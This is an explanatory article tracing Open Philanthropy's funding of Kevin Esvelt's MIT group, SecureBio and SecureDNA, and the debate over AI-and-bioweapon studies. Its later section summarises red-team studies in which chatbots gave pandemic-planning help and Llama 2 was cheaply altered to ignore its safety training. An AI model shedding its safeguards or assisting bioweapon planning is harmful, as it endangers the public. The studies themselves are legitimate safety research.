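# Who funds Kevin Esvelt's biosecurity work: Open Philanthropy, MIT, SecureBio and SecureDNA

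## Open Philanthropy's grants to the MIT laboratory, 2019 to 2025

Kevin Esvelt is an American biologist who leads the Sculpting Evolution research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Media Lab. He also co-founded two biosecurity organisations, the US nonprofit SecureBio and the Swiss foundation SecureDNA. Biosecurity is the effort to prevent and contain dangerous outbreaks, whether they start in nature, in a laboratory accident or in an attack. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has given millions of dollars to the MIT group and more than that to SecureBio.

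Esvelt trained as a biochemist at Harvard, where he invented a way to evolve useful proteins quickly using viruses that infect bacteria. He then worked with the geneticist George Church on CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. In 2013 he saw that CRISPR could power a gene drive, a genetic element that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of the usual half, and so can spread through a wild population. According to MIT's *Emerging Technologies* (2026), a list of faculty biographies, he and his colleagues broke with scientific custom by publishing the idea and asking for safeguards before they had built a gene drive. At the Media Lab he continued to work on ecological engineering, including a project to breed mice immune to Lyme disease for Nantucket, but turned increasingly to biosecurity. He argues that many researchers can now assemble dangerous viruses and that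 little prevents misuse. MIT gave him tenure from 1 July 2026, and the MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt Granted Tenure* credits him with work in both ecological engineering and biosecurity.

### Where Open Philanthropy's money comes from

Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, the former journalist Cari Tuna. In 2011 the couple started a foundation called Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

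Because of this history, the grant announcements use the word "recommends". A member of Open Philanthropy's staff, the grant investigator, looks into the proposal, Open Philanthropy recommends the grant, and Good Ventures usually pays. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes the organisation as having worked for most of its history "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Both organisations publish the grants, so adding their lists together counts the same money twice. For example, Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology Media Lab — Kevin Esvelt's Research (2021)* repeats Open Philanthropy's announcement almost word for word.

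Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to preventing global catastrophes and considers engineered pandemics among the most serious. Coefficient Giving (2025) lists three criteria for choosing causes, which effective altruists also use: how many individuals a problem affects and how badly, how little philanthropic money it already attracts, and how much additional money would help. The Good Ventures database also has "Effective Altruism" as a grant topic, which includes $2,893,125 in February 2020 for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that came out of the movement. These ties don't mean that every recipient is an effective altruist, since Good Ventures also funds malaria prevention and road safety.

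The new name reflects a wider set of donors. Coefficient Giving says it directed over $100 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 up to November. By then, the couple had given more than $4 billion through it. All the MIT awards described below came before the name change.

### Five awards to the Media Lab

Between March 2019 and March 2025, Open Philanthropy announced five awards totaling $5,802,881 to the Media Lab for Esvelt's research or closely related work.

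| Award date | Amount | Term | Stated purpose | Grant investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | $1,000,000 | Two years | Global catastrophic risks, global health, animal welfare | Claire Zabel |
| October 2020 | $890,000 | Three years | Secure screening of DNA synthesis orders | Andrew Snyder-Beattie |
| March 2021 | $1,000,000 | Two years | Biosecurity | Andrew Snyder-Beattie |
| December 2022 | $2,648,881 | Three years | Biosecurity, mainly early detection | Not named |
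| March 2025 | $264,000 | Not stated | The group's research and related activities | Not named |

The 2019 grant gave Esvelt broad discretion over how to use the money. Open Philanthropy wrote only that he "plans to use this funding" for research in three fields, two of which need not involve pandemics. It filed the grant under global catastrophic risks in general rather than under its biosecurity programme.

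Open Philanthropy's October 2020 grant of $890,000 was for DNA screening research at the Media Lab, Aarhus University in Denmark, Northeastern University in Boston and the Weizmann Institute in Israel. Screening means checking orders placed with companies that make DNA for sequences that belong to dangerous pathogens. The grant announcement does not give the split between the four institutions or mention Esvelt by name. When Open Philanthropy renewed his own funding five months later, it described the new grant as following its "March 2019 support" and did not mention the screening grant, so it seems to have treated the two separately. The screening grant belongs in the list because it paid for the line of research that became SecureDNA, but some of it presumably went to the other three institutions. Without it, the awards for Esvelt's own research come to $4,912,881.

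The March 2021 renewal was for the same sum and the same two-year term, but its description no longer mentioned global health or animal welfare. In December 2022, Open Philanthropy narrowed the purpose again, to research "primarily focused on early detection of biosecurity threats", and paid about $883,000 a year, up from $500,000 a year under each of the earlier grants to Esvelt. His group already had a project that fit this purpose, the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which was then part of Sculpting Evolution. The project aimed to find pathogens that nobody was yet looking for, because most monitoring can detect only biological signatures specified in advance.

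In under four years, the stated purpose narrowed from three broad fields to mainly one kind of defence. It is unclear whether the funder or the laboratory drove the change. Esvelt's interests moved in the same direction, especially after COVID-19, though the 2019 grant already covered catastrophic risks a year before the pandemic. The source of the money also changed. Every award after 2019 fell under Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme, which had no obvious reason to pay for animal welfare. The grant announcements are only two or three sentences long, and Media Lab staff reviewed the first three before publication. They are good evidence of what both parties were content to make public, but poor evidence of who asked for what.

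The last award reversed the trend by supporting the group's "research and related activities" in general. Open Philanthropy called it a "gift" and titled it "General Support" in its list of biosecurity grants. It is also the smallest of the five. By 2025 the detection work was based at SecureBio, which received larger grants of its own. No later award to the laboratory is on record, but a small award to MIT in 2026 could easily go unlisted. Since Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, each of its funds shows a set of featured grants, and the single shared database is gone.

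These sums are modest for Open Philanthropy. In 2022 alone, it gave $13,277,348 to a different MIT project, on trends in AI and their effects, more than twice what the Media Lab received for Esvelt's work in six years. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on biosecurity cites hundreds of millions of dollars awarded to date and over $100 million expected in 2026.

### Money that reached the group by other routes

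Open Philanthropy gave some of its support for Sculpting Evolution to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) rather than to MIT. BERI is a public charity, founded in 2017, that helps university researchers who work on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. It usually gives its partners goods and services instead of cash. In a call for applicants, BERI (2022) offered to buy equipment, food and software, keep an Uber account for travel, and hire experts for research support, all free of charge. It said it already did this at several universities, including MIT.

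A professor at a rich university may still need a charity to buy his software, because universities have slow purchasing and hiring rules that BERI can bypass. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — University Collaboration Program* quotes the funder's reason for a later grant to BERI, that the help "would be difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". Such spending does not pass through MIT's accounts, so a tally of the laboratory's grants at MIT will miss it.

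Open Philanthropy lists four grants to BERI for its collaboration with Esvelt's group, totaling $451,571 over two years, and notes that it updated the amount in March 2023. It separately lists $100,000 for the same group in March 2022, which it says follows its November 2021 support. It is unclear whether the $100,000 is one of the four grants. The update came a year after the $100,000 award, so the larger figure may include it. But Open Philanthropy uses "follows" for new money elsewhere in its list, and a grant with its own entry would normally be an addition. These grants therefore total between $451,571 and $551,571, which brings the total for the laboratory and its close collaborators to roughly $6.3 million.

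Even that may be incomplete, because BERI has other backers. By July 2022, BERI had received over $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, over $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, and several million more from others, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. If BERI spent any of its general funds on Esvelt's group, no grant list would show it.

Open Philanthropy also funded teaching by Michael Specter, a journalist who wrote about Esvelt's gene drive work for *The New Yorker* in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Michael Specter — Course Development Support* records $85,000 in November 2021 for him to teach a course with Esvelt at MIT and develop a seminar for the university's science journalism fellows. Open Philanthropy's *Michael Specter — Existential Risk Courses at MIT* records $110,000 in September 2022 for him to continue teaching the courses, and Good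 Ventures' *Michael Specter — Existential Risk Courses at MIT (2023)* records another $60,000 for the same purpose a year later. The total above excludes this $255,000 because it funded Specter's work, not the laboratory.

The Specter grants also came from a different budget, that of the programme now called "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building" and formerly "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Longtermism is the view that the interests of future generations deserve great weight today. Open Philanthropy had invited applications for courses on subjects close to its own grantmaking. Of all the grants in this section, these three are the most plainly connected with spreading the funder's concerns, and a critic would notice the journalism seminar first.

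### What makes a gift different from a grant

Universities distinguish gifts from grants, and the distinction affects who controls the money and how much of it reaches the research. *Gifts vs. Grants* (Canizares, Nessralla and colleagues, 2017), which explained MIT's rules to its research administrators, describes a grant as "an exchange of value". The funder gets a specific statement of work, a detailed budget and reports on the results. It may also have the right to audit the books or share in intellectual property, and it normally gets unspent money back at the end of a fixed period. The donor of a gift may name a purpose or topic, but MIT keeps some discretion over the activities and the spending. The donor sees only a very general budget, gets no specific report of research results and has no claim on unspent money.

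MIT also charges overhead for buildings and shared administration. In 2017 it added 59% to most direct costs of a research grant, whoever the sponsor was. On a gift, the charge depended on what the money paid for: 59% on the salaries of non-faculty staff, 10% on graduate research assistants, materials and equipment, and nothing on faculty salaries.

Those rates have probably changed somewhat since, but if they still applied, the $264,000 from 2025 would pay for about $166,000 of research as a research grant, with about $98,000 going to overhead. As a gift spent on graduate students and laboratory supplies, it would pay for $240,000. A gift spent entirely on a staff scientist would have no advantage over a grant, because the full 59% overhead rate applies to that salary either way.

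MIT may not have treated the four earlier awards as grants in its own sense, because foundations call nearly everything they give a grant, while MIT goes by the terms of the agreement. The two- and three-year terms suggest sponsored research, since Canizares and colleagues count a defined end date as one sign of it, but the loose wording of 2019 and 2021 suggests gifts. The line can be hard to draw. The US Supreme Court declined to define a gift in 1960, and the MIT lawyer in the presentation summed up the Court's guidance as "Good luck, you are on your own!" If MIT's usual rules applied, the 2025 gift left Open Philanthropy with very little formal say over how the group spent it. Open Philanthropy could still have informal influence, since a laboratory that hopes for renewal every two or three years has some reason to keep its funder happy, whether the money is classed as a gift or as sponsored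 research.

### The laboratory's other funders

Esvelt's laboratory always had other funders besides Open Philanthropy. In 2020, Esvelt won an Early Career Development Award from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic science outside medicine. The Hertz Foundation, which had supported him as a graduate student, announced that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, was funding his gene drive research. The Media Lab also collects fees from member companies, and some of that money may support its research groups.

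Open Philanthropy's share of the laboratory's income cannot be worked out from this, because neither the laboratory's yearly budget nor the division of the screening grant among the four institutions is public. The NSF award allows a rough comparison. Awards of that kind generally start at $400,000 or $500,000 over five years, depending on the field, which is $80,000 or $100,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant alone came to almost nine times the higher figure per year. However, DARPA contracts can be worth millions of dollars, and a large one could have made the Defense Department the bigger funder in some years.

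## How SecureBio and SecureDNA grew out of the laboratory

Esvelt built both organisations around one plan, which he calls "Delay, Detect, Defend". It starts from his prediction that thousands of people will be able to release new pandemics. Delay means slowing the spread of that ability by keeping the genomes of dangerous pathogens out of circulation, screening orders for synthetic DNA and deterring people who might share new hazards. Detect means finding an outbreak early, even if the pathogen is new. Defend means physically blocking infection, for example with better protective equipment for essential workers or with far-UVC, a short-wavelength ultraviolet light that neutralises germs in indoor air. The plan doesn't rely on new vaccines because their development is, according to SecureBio's *Securing the future against catastrophic pandemics*, extremely expensive and "unacceptably slow".

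SecureBio started in 2022 with little more than this framework, as Benjamin Mueller, now its executive director, recalled in January 2024. He was speaking with SoGive, a group that advises donors, whose notes appear in *Call notes with SecureBio*. Mueller had come from a financial technology company about two years before the call.

Of the plan's three parts, Delay, Detect and Defend, the core of the first, DNA screening, has since moved to SecureDNA. Detect became SecureBio's larger early project and is now its Detection division. SecureBio has stopped active work on protective equipment and far-UVC, so neither organisation is actively pursuing Defend.

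SecureBio's other division, AI, grew out of a problem that was not originally central to the plan. Mueller, in his part of Donoughe's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, describes it as a "bootstrapped initiative" that responded to demand from AI companies for help in judging what their models could do in biology. In early 2024 its funding was still insecure. SecureBio told SoGive that the AI work cost $700,000 every six months and that core funds would cover it only until March or April. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that the team tripled its headcount in 2025.

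### Two legal homes

SecureBio is a tax-exempt 501(c)(3) charity in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its board of directors, not MIT, is legally responsible for its money and conduct, even though SecureBio began with an MIT professor's research programme and shared a project with his laboratory for two years. Intellispect, a database of US charities, classes SecureBio as independent of any larger organisation.

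SecureDNA began as a collaboration between academics and software developers in the United States, China and Europe. It makes free software that screens DNA orders for hazardous sequences. DNA companies do not want to reveal their customers' orders, and a readable list of hazardous sequences could help an attacker, so SecureDNA uses cryptography to compare the orders with the list without exposing either. Its advisers therefore include Ron Rivest and Adi Shamir, two of the inventors of the widely used RSA encryption system.

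SecureBio once presented this software as its own contribution to Delay, and its website still lists SecureDNA among its projects. But SecureDNA is now an independent Swiss foundation. Such foundations have no owners or shareholders, so Esvelt does not own any part of SecureDNA, although he co-founded it. A foundation council governs it, and SecureBio's board has no automatic authority over it. A Swiss public authority checks that the foundation uses its assets for its stated purpose.

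SecureDNA wants DNA companies around the world, including in China, to use its service, and being based in Switzerland also helps it promote the service as politically neutral. An American university or charity might have found neutrality harder to claim.

### Six grants to SecureBio

Open Philanthropy listed six grants to SecureBio made between November 2022 and March 2025, totalling $9,476,487. That is about $3.7 million more than it gave the Media Lab in five awards over a period well over twice as long.

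| Award date | Amount | Term | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $1,420,937 | Three years | Research on reducing risks from advanced biotechnology |
| August 2023 | $570,000 | Not stated | Pathogen early-warning project led by Jeff Kaufman |
| November 2024 | $4,000,000 | Three years | General support |
| February 2025 | $3,430,000 | Not stated | Nucleic Acid Observatory |
| March 2025 | $37,000 | Not stated | Measuring how a group of experts performs on a virology test |
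| March 2025 | $18,550 | Not stated | Online dashboard of AI models' results in biology |

Open Philanthropy initially announced $340,000 for the second grant, which supports Kaufman's project, and raised the total to $570,000 in October 2024. The larger figure includes the original $340,000.

The largest grant, $4 million, has the fewest conditions. According to Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support*, it supports the organisation as a whole, so SecureBio can spend it on detection, AI, salaries or rent. Grants specifically for detection also come to exactly $4 million. Another $55,550, or 0.6% of the total, was specifically for AI.

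Those two AI grants came from Open Philanthropy's programme on risks from advanced AI, while the other four came from its biosecurity programme. Both are for measuring AI abilities. SecureBio had written the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark that compares AI models with expert virologists working alone. This might make a model look better than it would against a research team. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* describes the $37,000 grant as paying for a study of experts working together. The dashboard would let outsiders follow the scores of new models.

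Open Philanthropy's general support grant could have covered a large part of SecureBio's AI work, and the 2022 research grant had a broad enough purpose to include some. It is unclear how the money was split between divisions.

There is probably a seventh grant. Mueller and Donoughe write that in 2025 the AI team "secured a multi-year Coefficient Giving grant" that let it hire and plan further ahead, but they give no amount or date. None of the six grants fits this description well. The general support grant is multi-year, but Open Philanthropy dated it November 2024 and gave it to SecureBio as a whole. The large 2025 grant was for detection, and the two AI grants that year were tiny. SecureBio may have finalised the general support grant in early 2025 and assigned part of it to AI, but a separate award fits the description better, so the $9.48 million is best read as a minimum.

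### Why the yearly shares mislead

For comparison with these grants, SecureBio reported revenue of about $3.4 million in 2022, $4.3 million in 2023 and $7.3 million in 2024 in its tax filings. It spent $2.9 million in 2023 and $4.3 million in 2024, according to Intellispect and Impala, another charity database.

| Year | SecureBio's revenue | Open Philanthropy awards dated that year | Awards as a share of revenue |
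|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3.4 million | $1.42 million | 42% |
| 2023 | $4.3 million | $0.57 million | 13% |
| 2024 | $7.3 million | $4.00 million | 55% |

SecureBio's dependence on Open Philanthropy was almost certainly steadier than these percentages suggest, with their near-end to it in 2023 and new high afterward. The first grant was for three years, so SecureBio could still spend it in 2023 and 2024, and the $4 million grant arrived with only weeks of 2024 left.

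Accounting rules make the swings worse. Under US rules, a charity normally records an unconditional promise as revenue when the donor makes it, even if the donor will pay in instalments over several years. If the donor attaches conditions, the charity records the money as it meets them. SecureBio appears to have recorded a large promise in 2024. Impala counts five grants to SecureBio, with a median of $190,000 and a largest grant of about $507,000 in 2024. Together they cannot exceed about $1.6 million, far below revenue of $7.3 million. A $4 million promise that Good Ventures had not yet paid would explain most of the gap. Payments for services and donors missing from the database could also explain some of it.

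SecureBio ended 2024 with net assets of $7.8 million, almost two years' spending at that year's rate. Its surpluses in 2023 and 2024 imply that it ended 2022, its first year, with roughly $3.3 million, so it spent very little of its revenue that year.

A fairer method is to spread each grant over its term and compare the annual amount with SecureBio's spending. The first grant comes to about $474,000 a year, or 16% of 2023 spending. The general support grant comes to $1.33 million a year, or 31% of 2024 spending, though SecureBio would use nearly all of it later. Kaufman's grant has no stated term and would raise the percentage in both years.

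Open Philanthropy was SecureBio's largest known donor over the three years, with awards equal to about 40% of its revenue. That share may well have risen in 2025, when the grant for the Nucleic Acid Observatory alone equaled 80% of SecureBio's spending in the previous year.

### Other donors close to effective altruism

Some of the remaining money came from donors with similar priorities. Founders Pledge is a charity whose members, mostly entrepreneurs, promise to donate part of what they earn when they sell their companies. It researches where they should give and has close ties to effective altruism. Founders Pledge's *SecureBio* recommends the organisation for its focus on the most extreme events and for Esvelt's strengths as "a security-minded scientist". It also advises members to give unrestricted money, partly to expand work on the misuse of language models.

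Cause IQ, a third charity database, lists grants to SecureBio of $548,000 from Founders Pledge and $1,160,000 from the Aphorism Foundation, whose connection with effective altruism, if any, is unclear. Founders Pledge probably gave more than once. It donated in 2024, but the $548,000 is larger than any single grant Impala found for that year, so it was likely given in another year. Vanguard Charitable, which also gave in 2024, manages donor-advised funds, which let people recommend gifts without making their names public.

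A recommendation can also bring in other donors. SoGive contacted SecureBio in 2024 because Founders Pledge had recommended it. Donors who rely on the same few researchers are less independent of one another than they appear.

Open Philanthropy's award does not account for about $2 million of the 2022 revenue. The FTX Future Fund is a plausible but unconfirmed source of some of that money. It gave away money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, followed effective altruist priorities and funded biosecurity until the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022.

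SecureDNA has its own connection to this group of donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant recommendations mainly for Jaan Tallinn, recommended $1.5 million for SecureDNA, with SecureBio as the charity that would receive the money. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* warns that some recommendations may not become grants if they prove too difficult or slow for Tallinn to complete.

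Sending money for a Swiss foundation through an American charity is common, because US donors face extra checks when they give abroad. But it makes the accounts less clear, because the money would count as SecureBio's revenue even if SecureDNA did the work. SecureBio's board would also have to make sure the money served a charitable purpose. The two organisations can therefore be legally separate and still depend on each other for a large payment.

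SecureDNA's *Our Team* names managers, advisers and seven partner universities, but no donors. Swiss foundations report to their supervisory authority and generally don't have to publish their accounts. American charities must publish a tax return but may withhold most donors' names. The best evidence of who funds SecureDNA and SecureBio therefore comes from donors that publish their grants, whether or not they have to, which makes Open Philanthropy unusually visible.

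### The Nucleic Acid Observatory, grant by grant

The Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO) moved from the laboratory to SecureBio and kept the same funder throughout. It uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for chosen viruses. The team then looks for suspicious patterns. These include sequences that become exponentially more common from week to week, as they would in an outbreak, and signs of genetic engineering, such as a known virus joined to a sequence that does not belong there.

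The NAO started in 2021 as a project of Sculpting Evolution. Open Philanthropy had renewed Esvelt's funding for biosecurity in general that March, and some of that money may have helped start the NAO. In 2022 the NAO became a joint project of MIT and the newly founded SecureBio. Open Philanthropy then gave SecureBio $1,420,937 in November for biosecurity research and MIT $2,648,881 in December, mainly for early detection.

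For the next two years, one team worked under both MIT and SecureBio. The August 2023 grant for Kaufman's early-warning project went to SecureBio while the larger detection award was still running at MIT, so either institution's grants alone show only part of the team's funding.

During this period the team studied where to look for a new virus. SecureBio's *Blog* lists its work on wastewater, indoor air, pooled nasal swabs and donated blood. Wastewater covers many people cheaply, but it contains mostly bacteria and other irrelevant material, so the team has to pay for a lot of sequencing to find a rare human virus.

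In November 2024, the NAO finished leaving MIT, Open Philanthropy awarded SecureBio its $4 million in general support, and Kaufman and two colleagues published an appeal for donations to the NAO. The NAO still had reason to seek donations because the grant was for all of SecureBio over three years, and a larger sequencing programme would quickly have used up the NAO's share.

Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* records a February 2025 grant of $3,430,000 for the NAO itself, to increase its sequencing and develop early-warning systems. Open Philanthropy described this as following its August 2023 support, the grant for Kaufman's project. It did not mention the December 2022 MIT award, which was larger than the August 2023 grant and had a three-year term. It is unclear whether any of the MIT money moved with the team to SecureBio.

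Open Philanthropy's awards to MIT and SecureBio for detection total as much as $6.65 million, excluding general support, but the true figure could be lower because the MIT award was only "primarily" for detection. The move also had a financial advantage because new grants no longer incurred MIT's high overhead on sponsored research, though SecureBio now had to pay for its own offices and administration.

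The NAO kept its separate name until March 2026, when it became SecureBio Detection. Kaufman explained that new contacts often asked on calls how the NAO and SecureBio were related. The separate brand had made sense while the project belonged to two organisations, but no longer did.

### Shared people, then and now

In early 2024, the laboratory and SecureBio still overlapped so much that they were hard to tell apart. In *Request for Information by NIST on its E.O. 14110 Responsibilities*, Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024) advised the US government's standards agency on how to test AI models for biological risks. They wrote as "We at SecureBio" and called Sculpting Evolution SecureBio's "affiliated MIT research group", but all three signed with MIT job titles and email addresses.

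The letter cites a 2023 paper on language models with the same mixture of authors. The nine include Esvelt and his student Geetha Jeyapragasan, SecureBio's Mueller and Tiffany Tzeng, and Lennart Justen and Simon Grimm, who also wrote for the NAO. An award to any of these groups could have supported people who worked on the paper, even if the award's stated purpose was unrelated to AI.

The overlap shrank in the autumn of 2024. Esvelt left SecureBio's board in September, Mueller replaced Vaishnav Sunil as treasurer the same month, and the NAO completed its move two months later. The board still kept a link with the early project through William Bradshaw, who had co-written an NAO article on air sampling in February 2022 and is listed as a board member in Impala's summary of the 2024 filing.

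SecureBio has recruited the leaders of its AI division from outside the laboratory. Seth Donoughe was a postdoctoral researcher in Chicago when Mueller met him in February 2024. Donoughe directed the division until 2026, then moved to the research organisation RAND and stayed on as a senior adviser. His successor, Jasper Götting, is a virologist who joined SecureBio in spring 2024. One of Götting's deputies, Andrew Liu, has worked on cryptographic DNA screening, which is SecureDNA's field.

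At SecureDNA, Jens Berlips manages the foundation, Leonard Foner leads software and security, and Kirsten Engel handles partnerships. The foundation's links to the laboratory are mostly through its advisers. SecureDNA lists Brian Wang, a former postdoctoral researcher under Esvelt, as an adviser, and Dana Gretton, who worked in the group as a graduate student, as a past adviser. Ivan Damgård at Aarhus, Daniel Wichs at Northeastern and Shamir at the Weizmann Institute are also advisers and are linked to the 2020 screening grant.

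Mueller has held posts at both SecureBio and SecureDNA, which makes him the most direct link between them after Esvelt. SecureBio's two divisions have grown closer since the break with MIT. Mueller and Donoughe describe an AI tool that the teams built together to sort the sequences the detection system flags and pass the most worrying ones to human experts.

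## The dispute over who paid for research on AI and biological weapons

Concern about Open Philanthropy's influence on biosecurity predates the dispute over AI. In 2019 Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists whether "splashy philanthropy" would turn her field towards the wrong risks. Biological risks range from natural outbreaks to laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, and she considered global catastrophes among the least likely. She argued that Open Philanthropy's heavy funding of work on such catastrophes was absorbing much of the field's experienced research capacity, and that the organisation had become powerful faster than scholars could study its effects. In *Ignore Bill Gates* (2017), she had already criticised Gates's warnings about bioterrorism, which she feared would draw attention away from state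 weapons programmes.

Effective altruists discussed the 2019 article on their forum, and some took it seriously. The person who posted it had talked to biosecurity researchers and become convinced that one funder could strongly influence a field. The researchers were glad of the money but wary of how suddenly it had changed which work was easy to fund. Others replied that governments also steer research, and that they neglect rare disasters because future generations cannot vote. One participant asked why catastrophes deserved less money even after allowing for how many people they would kill. The answer was that Lentzos thought terrorists lacked the skill and motive, which affects the likelihood of an attack but not of accidents or natural pandemics.

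### Two experiments with chatbots

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) describes a one-hour exercise in an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. Esvelt conceived the exercise, in which students and instructors without a scientific background tried to get chatbots to help them plan a pandemic. They worked in three groups of three or four, each with one computer and a choice of chatbots, including GPT-4. The chatbots refused only occasionally. They named four dangerous viruses, outlined how someone might obtain them and suggested alternatives for a person without laboratory skills.

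Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists had credibly identified some. They recommended outside testing of models before release, removing the riskiest papers from training data and screening all synthetic DNA. They describe their methods far more modestly, as a "qualitative classroom exercise" without detailed records, and they based the paper on what the groups reported at the end of the hour. The students had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics. No group attempted the task without a chatbot, and students could use search engines on their own devices, so it is impossible to tell from the exercise what the chatbots added.

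Four months later, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) studied open models in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model privately and alter it. The researchers organised a hackathon at which 17 people, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, put openly malicious requests to two versions of Meta's Llama 2. One was the standard version. The other was "Spicy", which outside developers had altered to ignore its safety training and the researchers had trained further on virology papers. The target was a historical virus that the researchers considered very unlikely to spread today.

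The standard version almost always refused to help, while Spicy almost always tried. In one to three hours, nobody gathered enough information to obtain the virus, though one participant came very close. Participants lost a lot of time to facts and references that the models had made up. Creating Spicy cost about $200, while renting the computers to train Llama 2 from scratch would have cost millions. The hackathon showed that removing a model's refusals is cheap, but it could not show how much Spicy helped, because nobody worked with the web alone for comparison.

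Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection. They claimed only that chatbots make the information quicker to find and easier to understand, not that it was unavailable elsewhere, and they argued that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". They proposed making developers who release model weights, or fail to keep them secure, liable for any resulting catastrophes and requiring them to carry insurance.

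The hackathon paper states that Open Philanthropy funded it. The classroom paper names no funder, but it was probably connected to Open Philanthropy. The journalist Michael Specter, one of its authors, supervised the exercise with Soice, and Open Philanthropy had supported his teaching with Esvelt at MIT since 2021. If the course was Safeguarding the Future, Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the class in which the experiment took place, though not necessarily for the paper.

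### Politico and *Propaganda or Science*

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published in Politico on 13 October, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" the year before. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity. RAND, a think tank that advises the government, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and its chief executive was urging Congress to license advanced AI.

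Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine told Bordelon that the organization had played no active role in screening or placing the fellows. He would not say how much it had spent on them since the first grant of nearly $3 million. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported that Good Ventures donated $11.8 million to Horizon in 2023. RAND replied that its rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis.

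In a second Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (December 2023), Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, criticized a study of whether models like ChatGPT could speed up the development of bioweapons. Open Philanthropy had funded the researchers. Raji said anyone could find the same material on Google. The study was probably the classroom exercise, since the hackathon tested only Llama 2.

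The most careful criticism came from 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a forum where many people work on AI risk. In *Propaganda or Science*, posted the same autumn, 1a3orn traced every citation about biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly. 1a3orn thought good evidence had to show that chatbots provide information people cannot easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of information stops people from making biological weapons. With atomic bombs, for example, the obstacle is getting refined uranium, not learning the physics. None of the sources met this standard. The best were statements from the AI company Anthropic, which had not published its data, and much of the rest led back to the classroom exercise.

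The hackathon paper appeared while 1a3orn was writing, and 1a3orn assessed it in the same way. Critics had already complained that the researchers trained Spicy on public virology papers and then blamed the model for information it had learned from them. Gopal and colleagues revised the paper to say that this training had made no appreciable difference, but 1a3orn pointed out that they described no experiment comparing versions of Spicy trained with and without the virology papers.

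One of the hackathon paper's authors replied on LessWrong that the team had discussed including a comparison group with only Google but decided against it. The author agreed that, without one, the paper did not show that existing open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. The author still defended the warning about future models, arguing that they would act as cheap expert tutors as well as search tools. This argument is reasonable, and models have improved enormously since, but it rests on a forecast for which the hackathon provided little evidence.

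A SecureBio employee, who disclosed being funded by Open Philanthropy, added that people in the field often have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn accepted this but replied that an organisation asking for laws based on secret evidence must be beyond reproach in its reasoning and funding, and should also pay trusted critics to work with it.

### Four claims about the funder

1a3orn left open whether Open Philanthropy had paid for honest experiments that happened to lack control groups, or had got the result it wanted, which was "science" good enough for a footnote in papers against open models. Politico's sources described other kinds of influence. Between them, the critics claimed that Open Philanthropy dictates results, picks people who already agree with it and sets the field's agenda, and that its grantees cite one another. The evidence differs greatly from one claim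 to the next.

Little evidence supports the idea that Open Philanthropy dictates results. 1a3orn gave no example of it asking a researcher for a particular finding. Someone who had spent a year and a half at another organisation that Open Philanthropy funded recalled only one project that the funder had requested. This recollection is weak evidence, because people who depend on a funder's grants have reason to think well of it.

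James Smith made a better reply by pointing to a paper, paid for by Open Philanthropy, that played down AI's contribution to biological risk. *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (Montague, 2023) argued that only a well-resourced group deliberately designing a weapon could produce a high-consequence biological agent. This would rule out an amateur with a chatbot, and Montague recommended watching for large weapons programmes instead of restricting access to biotechnology. He worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, both of which Open Philanthropy funded. 1a3orn seems to have cited the same paper as good news that effective altruists were ignoring, without mentioning who funded its author's employers.

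RAND's work is more telling because it tested the disputed question experimentally. In January 2024 RAND published the results of an exercise in which some teams planned biological attacks with a chatbot and the internet, and others with the internet alone. It found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $10 million for biosecurity the year before, so the same funder supported institutions that reached an alarming result and a reassuring one. RAND's exercise had the comparison group that Esvelt's colleagues had left out, but its teams used models with their safeguards in place, so it did not test the altered open models that worried Gopal and colleagues.

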